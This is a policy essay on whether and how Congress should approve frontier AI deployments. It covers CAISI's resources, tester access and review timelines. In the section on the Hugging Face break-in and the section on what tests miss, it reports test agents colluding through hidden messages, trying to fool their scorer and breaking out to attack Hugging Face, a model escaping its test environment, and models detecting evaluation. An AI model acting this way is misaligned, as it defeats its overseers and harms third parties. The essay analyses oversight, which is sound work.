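The FAA had 45 people to oversee one company. CAISI, the testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), probably has a few dozen for the whole AI industry. In the autumn of 2026, the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

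CAISI is small but good. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it could test what a model could do, not just what the filters let through. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says its technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

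Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, Transformer reports. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that British testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI can do some of its testing in classified settings, which may explain part of the difference.

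The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, before Mythos appeared. In the House, Obernolte proposed an amendment raising the amount in a CAISI bill to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported. According to Transformer, a House rule capped the amount at $20 million anyway. At the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring.

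This shortage matters most if the law sets a deadline. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. That could easily happen when several companies launch models within a few weeks, as they did that summer. The institute suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission to release.

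More money would not give CAISI influence. It seems to have tested Fable a few days before the government pulled it, but Transformer reports that the evaluation had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the White House was hostile to his former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

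In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that some people worry the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president would bring the center more prominence and money.

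The administration also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to press reports. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative, complained in August that its reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. NIST still lists technical guidance and assessments of Chinese models that CAISI published after June. The assessments CAISI no longer publishes seem to be mainly those of American systems, the ones Congress would vote on.

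Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency's director both helps set the secret threshold and decides which models count as covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests adding nonprofit research centers that already work for the government and take no money from developers.

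### Access by permission

The FAA could legally demand any document it wanted from Boeing, but American testers of AI models, inside and outside government, rely on what developers agree to show them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios they now get days with a model when they used to get weeks. They often share one connection that limits how many requests they can send.

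A limit on requests weakens a test in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose testers try *n* independent attacks on a model's safeguards and none succeeds. They can then be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below

*p ≈ 3 / n*

Even if 1,000 test attacks all fail, as many as 3 in 1,000 later attacks might still work. If users then made a million attempts, up to 3,000 could succeed. If testers could send 100,000 requests and all of them failed, that upper estimate would fall to about 30.

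The testers also need the developers' knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a credible government evaluator has to hire people from frontier companies, because hardly anyone else has the skills, and that some of them will go back. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Whoever writes the tests has a great deal of power over what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral.

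Outside help brings its own conflicts of interest. In October CAISI's partner Scale published a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The test may be excellent, but an agency with more chemists on staff would depend less on such partners.

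### What the tests miss

The calculation above assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and can learn to recognize when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves well only under observation could pass any number of tests, a problem Boeing's engineers didn't face when they tested wings in wind tunnels.

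Many tests have also become too easy. If every model scores 95%, the scores can't show which one is more dangerous. A developer may also have trained its model on the questions. Harder tests are expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build one around serious, unpublished software flaws, each of which can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Other bidders for such flaws include the Russian and North Korean governments.

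Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test. Khanna writes that in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment onto the open internet. American and British officials had assessed Kimi K3 together in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Moonshot, its developer, released the model that same month, and neither government could have prevented the release. Approval just before public release, whether by an agency or a legislature, comes too late to prevent an accident during testing.

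### Questions of fact and questions of value

Legislators have a better claim than experts to decide whether a risk is worth taking and who should bear it, but experts often decide this because nobody else has. The table shows four decisions and separates this political question from the technical question of what a system can do in each.

| Decision | Technical question | Political question |
|---|---|---|
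| Certifying the 737 MAX | What would MCAS do if its sensor failed? | How much checking should the FAA leave to Boeing? |
| Letting it fly after the first crash | How likely was another crash? | Was that risk acceptable while Boeing worked on a fix? |
| Approving aducanumab | Did it slow the disease? | How much doubt may patients accept, and who pays? |
| Withdrawing Fable | Could it do more harm than models already on sale? | Was that extra harm worth losing a useful product? |

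The original certification of the Boeing 737 MAX was mostly a technical failure. The FAA didn't know what the plane's MCAS flight-control software would do, and it would not have learned this from a vote in Congress. But Congress shared the blame for the policy of delegating so much certification work to manufacturers.

Officials understood the risk fairly well when they let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. An FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let airlines keep using the plane while Boeing changed the software, because officials thought the short-term risk was tolerable. Whether to accept that risk was also a political question, but passengers had no say in it, and the public saw the estimate only a year later, after the second crash.

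The FDA's advisers said the technical case for aducanumab was too weak. Accelerated approval then let officials give more weight to the wishes of patients who had few alternatives. Congress had endorsed that choice in general when it wrote the procedure into law. But the law doesn't let the FDA consider price, and Biogen first charged $56,000 a year. Medicare raised its 2022 premiums partly in case it had to cover the drug. Millions of people who would never take aducanumab therefore paid more, and no one at the FDA was responsible for considering whether that was fair.

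CAISI could compare Fable with its rivals, and that comparison should have settled most of the dispute, but the president's advisers apparently failed to give it much weight when they decided. Closing OTA was a political decision that Congress was entitled to make, but it left later members less able to understand the technical answers they received.

The two kinds of question overlap, because deciding how much evidence is enough depends on which mistake would be worse. The FDA has traditionally wanted two convincing trials. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Asking for the second trial keeps out more useless drugs but delays more good ones. Statisticians can't determine from these odds whether a country should accept that tradeoff.

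Congress has set standards of evidence for drugs without designing the trials itself. In 1962 it required drug makers to provide "substantial evidence" that their products work, and in 1997 it let the FDA accept one good trial with supporting evidence. It could do the same for AI by saying how sure an agency must be that a model won't help anyone build a biological weapon. For now, CAISI might have to report that no available test can make it that sure. Congress would then have to decide whether the model may be released anyway.

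## Fitting the models to frontier AI: what to vote on, and how long it takes

Before Congress could vote on deploying an AI system, it would have to define what event requires a vote. Finland's parliament votes on nuclear reactors, which change little for decades once built. But developers change frontier AI systems every few weeks, and they can make a system more dangerous without training a new model.

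### What counts as a deployment

A law could require a vote at any of six points.

| Event | Example from 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | The developer decides what to call new |
| An update under the same name | OpenAI changed the model behind the name "chat-latest" on August 6 | Outsiders may not notice |
| A new tool or permission | OpenAI let agents schedule their own follow-up tasks, October 23 | There are far too many |
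| Internal use | OpenAI's tests of an unreleased prototype in July | Nothing happens in public to prompt a vote |
| A government contract | OpenAI's service on the Defense Department's classified systems | One contract can cover many uses |
| Publication of weights | Google's Gemma 4, April 2 | A later refusal has no effect |

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how Congress might define which deployments need a vote. It requires a report whenever a developer deploys a frontier model that is new or includes a "substantial modification". Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A modification is substantial if it significantly changes how the developer deploys the model, such as by adding a feature or publishing the weights, and makes a risk assessment necessary. The Great American AI Act used the same trigger,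 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

These definitions may be good enough for a disclosure law, where a wrong classification only means that the public doesn't get a report. If the same definitions determined whether Congress voted, developers would have much more reason to exploit them.

Under the bill, the developer decides whether a modification is substantial, using the method set out in its own safety framework. The under secretary for AI security would write criteria limiting the developer's discretion, but the developer would still apply them first. In Finland, the government decided that Fennovoima's switch to a Russian reactor needed a second vote. Under the FRONTIER Act's approach, Fennovoima would have made the initial decision itself.

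The bill doesn't define "new" either. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company replaced the model behind "chat-latest" three times between June and October. On October 8, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer that wanted to avoid a vote could put a new model behind an old name, or add ten small features over a year, none of them significant by itself. It could also call a limited release an evaluation, as OpenAI might have done with its limited preview of GPT-5.6.

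The threshold for computing power leaves another gap. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model). The definition doesn't mention the computing power used to train a larger model whose answers a developer uses as training data, so a small model that learned from a very capable one might not be covered. The under secretary could raise the threshold, which could exempt some companies, but only Congress could lower it to cover more of them.

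A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, distinguishes publishing a model's weights from serving the model on the developer's own computers. That distinction would work well in a law requiring votes, because anyone can see whether the weights are available for download. But the draft also treats a person who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the result. If each of these developers needed a vote, Congress would have to consider models from thousands of hobbyists and small companies.

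In November, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts for advice on its wording, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Since the act would cover internal use, the sponsors have to decide at what point a company counts as using a model it is still training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running as agents, which are copies of a model that can take actions on a computer. OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities.

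According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI began the tests on July 7 and ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents' activity in a shared store of software packages and used the store to leave messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

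Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its secret answers. They wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, so hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool it. On July 11 they began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and about 700 agents joined in. According to OpenAI (2026), they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store, then used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers.

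METR's account has some limits. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, the company could remove confidential material from their report, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. But they had over a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, which is much better evidence than outsiders usually get.

The administration approved GPT-5.6 for broad release on July 8, the same day the agents set up their main message board. A congressional vote on GPT-5.6 that day would hardly have affected the break-in. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so Congress would never have voted on it under a rule requiring votes at public release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

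The break-in was not a deployment under the FRONTIER Act's definition, because OpenAI hadn't offered the prototype to anyone. The bill would still have required OpenAI to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. Greenblatt says agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports other early warnings. A June summary might have mentioned these signs, but only if OpenAI had recognized their importance.

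No federal agency knew in advance, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. His bill would have CAISI track how much AI research models do themselves, and let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures, including how much of this work no human reviews. Officials would learn more about unreleased models, but the bill wouldn't give them the power to stop a test.

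Congress could not sensibly vote on each test. It could instead set a rule for containing dangerous tests and have an agency inspect the computers, much as governments set rules for laboratories that handle deadly viruses. The rule would matter more if the law required proof that a model is safe before release. Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to test it, so that requirement could lead to more tests like the one that went wrong in July.

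### Counting the releases

A legislature's workload would depend first on how many systems it voted on. The three largest American developers list their launches publicly. The table covers launches from June through September 2026, excluding image, voice and specialist models.

| Developer | Launch dates | Named models | Most capable model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 8 | Fable 5 (with Mythos 5), Fable 5.1 (with Mythos 5.1) |
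| OpenAI | 4 | 7 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | 3 | 4 | None until Gemini 4 Argon in October |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 4 launches |

At this pace there would be 39 launch dates a year, 12 of them for a developer's most capable model. The summer was busier for at least one company. Anthropic's *Release notes* list four launch dates from January through May and six from June through September. But the pace has not obviously dropped since. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to the tracking site endoflife.date.

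The number of models is a poor measure of the danger. The table includes small, cheap models such as GPT-6 Luna, but not GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for tasks such as testing whether an attack works and offers only to security professionals it has approved. A legislature worried about cyberattacks would want to examine GPT-5.6 Cyber well before GPT-6 Luna.

The load on a legislature's debating time is

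*L = N × h / H*

where *N* is the number of cases a year, *h* is the hours of floor debate each one takes, and *H* is the total hours available. Suppose the US Senate has 1,000 hours of floor time a year, a round number chosen for the example. The Bundestag gives some troop extensions half an hour. The Senate allows up to 10 hours of debate on a resolution to cancel a federal regulation, and up to 30 hours on a measure after it has voted to end a filibuster. The two cases a year in the last row are also an assumption.

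| Releases that need a vote | Cases a year | Half an hour each | 10 hours each | 30 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every launch | 39 | 2% | 39% | 117% |
| Each developer's most capable models | 12 | 0.6% | 12% | 36% |
| The first model past a danger threshold | 2 | 0.1% | 2% | 6% |

If each launch got 10 hours of debate, senators would spend nearly two fifths of their debating time on three companies' products. Voting on twelve major models a year would be possible but would crowd out a lot of other business. Two votes a year would be easy to fit in.

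The results depend at least as much on *h* as on *N*. If Congress handed each model to a small panel, as the British Parliament did with railways, half an hour of floor time per model could be enough, and even 39 votes would take little time. However, most members would then be trusting the panel. The formula leaves out hearings and staff work, which take much longer than the final debate. It also leaves out other developers, such as Meta and the Chinese companies.

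Updates could greatly increase the load. OpenAI's changelog has 19 entries for October 2026, though several concern billing. If one in five were significant enough to need a vote, and Anthropic and Google made changes at the same rate, Congress would have to consider almost 140 updates a year in addition to the launches. At 10 hours each, the updates would take more time than the Senate has.

### GPT-5.6 on a calendar

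Suppose GPT-5.6 had gone through each of the procedures and been approved every time. The calendar starts on June 26, when OpenAI opened the limited preview. The votes start on July 8, by which time CAISI had tested the model.

| Procedure | Assumed time | Broad release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI decides alone | No outside review | June 26 |
| What happened in 2026 | The actual dates | July 9 |
| Vote at the Bundestag's usual speed | 16 to 30 days, no recess | July 24 to August 7 |
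| Review under the White House framework | The full 30 days | July 26 |
| Agency with a fixed deadline | 30 days, extended once by 30 | August 25 |
| Vote at the speed of Vermont's facial recognition law | 81 days | September 27 |
| Vote at Finland's fastest speed for a reactor | Just under three months | Early October |
| Agency at the FDA's target speed for urgent drugs | 60 days plus six months | Late February 2027 |
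| Inquiry and vote as at Kalkar | 15 months plus ten weeks | December 2027 |

The first date is probably too early. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. The government may therefore have delayed GPT-5.6 by only a few days, or not at all.

The vote dates assume that Congress would move as fast as the Bundestag, which is optimistic, and they fall around the start of Congress's usual August recess. If members had left before voting, GPT-5.6 could not have been deployed until September.

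OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight weeks after GPT-5.6. If approval of GPT-5.6 had taken until the end of September, customers would have received it after its successor was finished. If Congress could work on several models at once, this delay wouldn't create a growing backlog, but the public would use models about three months older than the best available. If Congress handled one model at a time and took 81 days on each, it could decide only four or five cases a year, while developers would produce about 12 major models.

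A somewhat longer review might have been worth the wait in this case. A 30-day review starting on June 26 would still have been under way on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in. The reviewers could have asked what GPT-5.6 Sol had done and whether its normal safeguards would have prevented it. But by July 21, the public had already been using Sol for nearly two weeks.

### The cost of waiting and the chance of recall

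Delay is worth its cost if the harm a review can be expected to prevent is greater than the benefit people lose while they wait. In a simple form, that means

*p × r × D × (1 − s) > c × t*

Here *p* is the chance that the model would cause a disaster if released without review, *r* is the chance that a review would catch the danger, *D* is the damage, and *s* is the share of that damage that a recall could still prevent. The benefit lost per week of delay is *c*, and *t* is the number of weeks.

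In an invented example, waiting costs $100 million a week, the review takes eight weeks, a disaster would cost $100 billion, and the review would catch half of all dangerous models. If the developer publishes the weights, recall is impossible and *s* is zero, so the delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1.6%. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and could prevent 90% of the damage by switching it off, the chance has to be above 16%.

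Nobody knows the true value of *p* for a frontier model, just as nobody knew it for the Kalkar reactor. But with these numbers, a review of published weights justifies ten times as much delay as a review of the same model on the developer's servers, whatever *p* is.

Developers can recall a model on their own servers within a day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would not affect weights that had already been downloaded or stolen, so a developer with poor security can lose the ability to recall a model it never meant to publish.

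Recall also works less well than the 90% figure suggests if nobody notices the harm in time. The agents at OpenAI used their main message board for days. Switching off a model also doesn't recover stolen data or repair a damaged power grid. For attacks that take minutes, even a model on the developer's own servers may deserve a careful review before release.

Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI says that Hugging Face used open-source models on its own systems to contain the break-in and reconstruct what happened. A law that kept capable open models off the market would take some tools away from defenders, and *c* should include that loss.

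One compromise would be to make developers run a model on their own servers for, say, six months before they could publish its weights. Customers could use the model during that time, and regulators would learn how people misuse it while a recall was still possible. Six months is also long enough for a legislature to vote, if it moves at the pace of Finland's or Vermont's. Critics could reasonably object that Chinese developers would publish similar weights in the meantime.

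### Four mixed designs

Congress could combine approval models. For example, it could vote only when an AI system first crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to carry out a major cyberattack without human help. An agency would handle everything below the threshold, and later systems of the same kind would have to meet the conditions in the first approval. Congress would probably have to vote only a few times a year, and each vote would concern a new danger.

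The weakness of a threshold rule is that someone has to measure the capability. OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold called "Cyber Critical". Fortune reports that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI said the model had not crossed the threshold. The White House restricted the release anyway. If the rule had relied on OpenAI's measurement, Congress would not have voted on a model that the White House considered too risky to release freely.

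In the weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published posts on "cyber-critical capabilities" and on Astra's safeguards, so Astra may have been its first model to need such a vote. But the company may already have been using a finished model internally by the time the model crosses a threshold in a test. The July tests show how much can go wrong at that stage. An agency would have to set the threshold, and developers would have to report as soon as a model crossed it in training.

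Alternatively, Congress could vote only on the government's coercive uses of AI, such as O'Keefe's protected uses, where the case for a vote is strongest. This would not address dangerous commercial products or accidents in a developer's laboratory.

Keeping an approval up to date would also be difficult. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13 and replaced it eight weeks later. A law approving that model by name could easily have taken longer than that to pass. If the law instead let the agency change models freely, Congress would no longer know what it had approved. The agency might also avoid the vote by hiring a contractor to run the AI and buying only the results, unless the law covered those purchases.

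Under another design, an agency would approve individual models, but its power to approve models in a given class would lapse every two years unless Congress renewed it. Members would debate two years of evidence on how the class had worked in practice and wouldn't have to judge single products. At the current pace, however, developers would release about 24 major models between votes, and the newest might have little in common with those Congress had in mind when it voted.

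The consequences of a lapse are hard to get right. If a lapse also ended existing approvals, a deadlocked Congress could outlaw software that millions of people used at work. Members would almost certainly renew the class to avoid that, regardless of the evidence, and party leaders could demand unrelated concessions in return. If a lapse stopped only new approvals, older models would stay on the market, but the agency could not approve safer replacements. In either case, people who had downloaded a model's weights could keep using them.

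Finally, the executive could permit a deployment in an emergency, on the condition that Congress approved it within 60 days. For example, hospitals under attack could get a defensive system immediately, and Congress would still decide whether to keep it. Germany's emergency rule for sending troops works similarly.

For AI, 60 days may be too long for the later vote to matter. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, so the executive could have replaced an emergency system with its successor and started a new 60-day period, much as presidents have treated one long conflict as a series of short ones. Congress could prevent this by tying the deadline to the system's purpose, so that a new model wouldn't restart it. Hospitals might also depend on the system by day 60, which would make it very hard for Congress to refuse approval. The emergency power would have to exclude the publication of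 weights, since a later vote could not reverse it.

Congress could use the same procedure for emergency restrictions. The controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, so with a 60-day deadline members would never have had to vote on them. A president could use a series of short restrictions to punish a company without asking for approval. Congress would need a much shorter deadline, or would have to rely on a judge to review restrictions during the first weeks.
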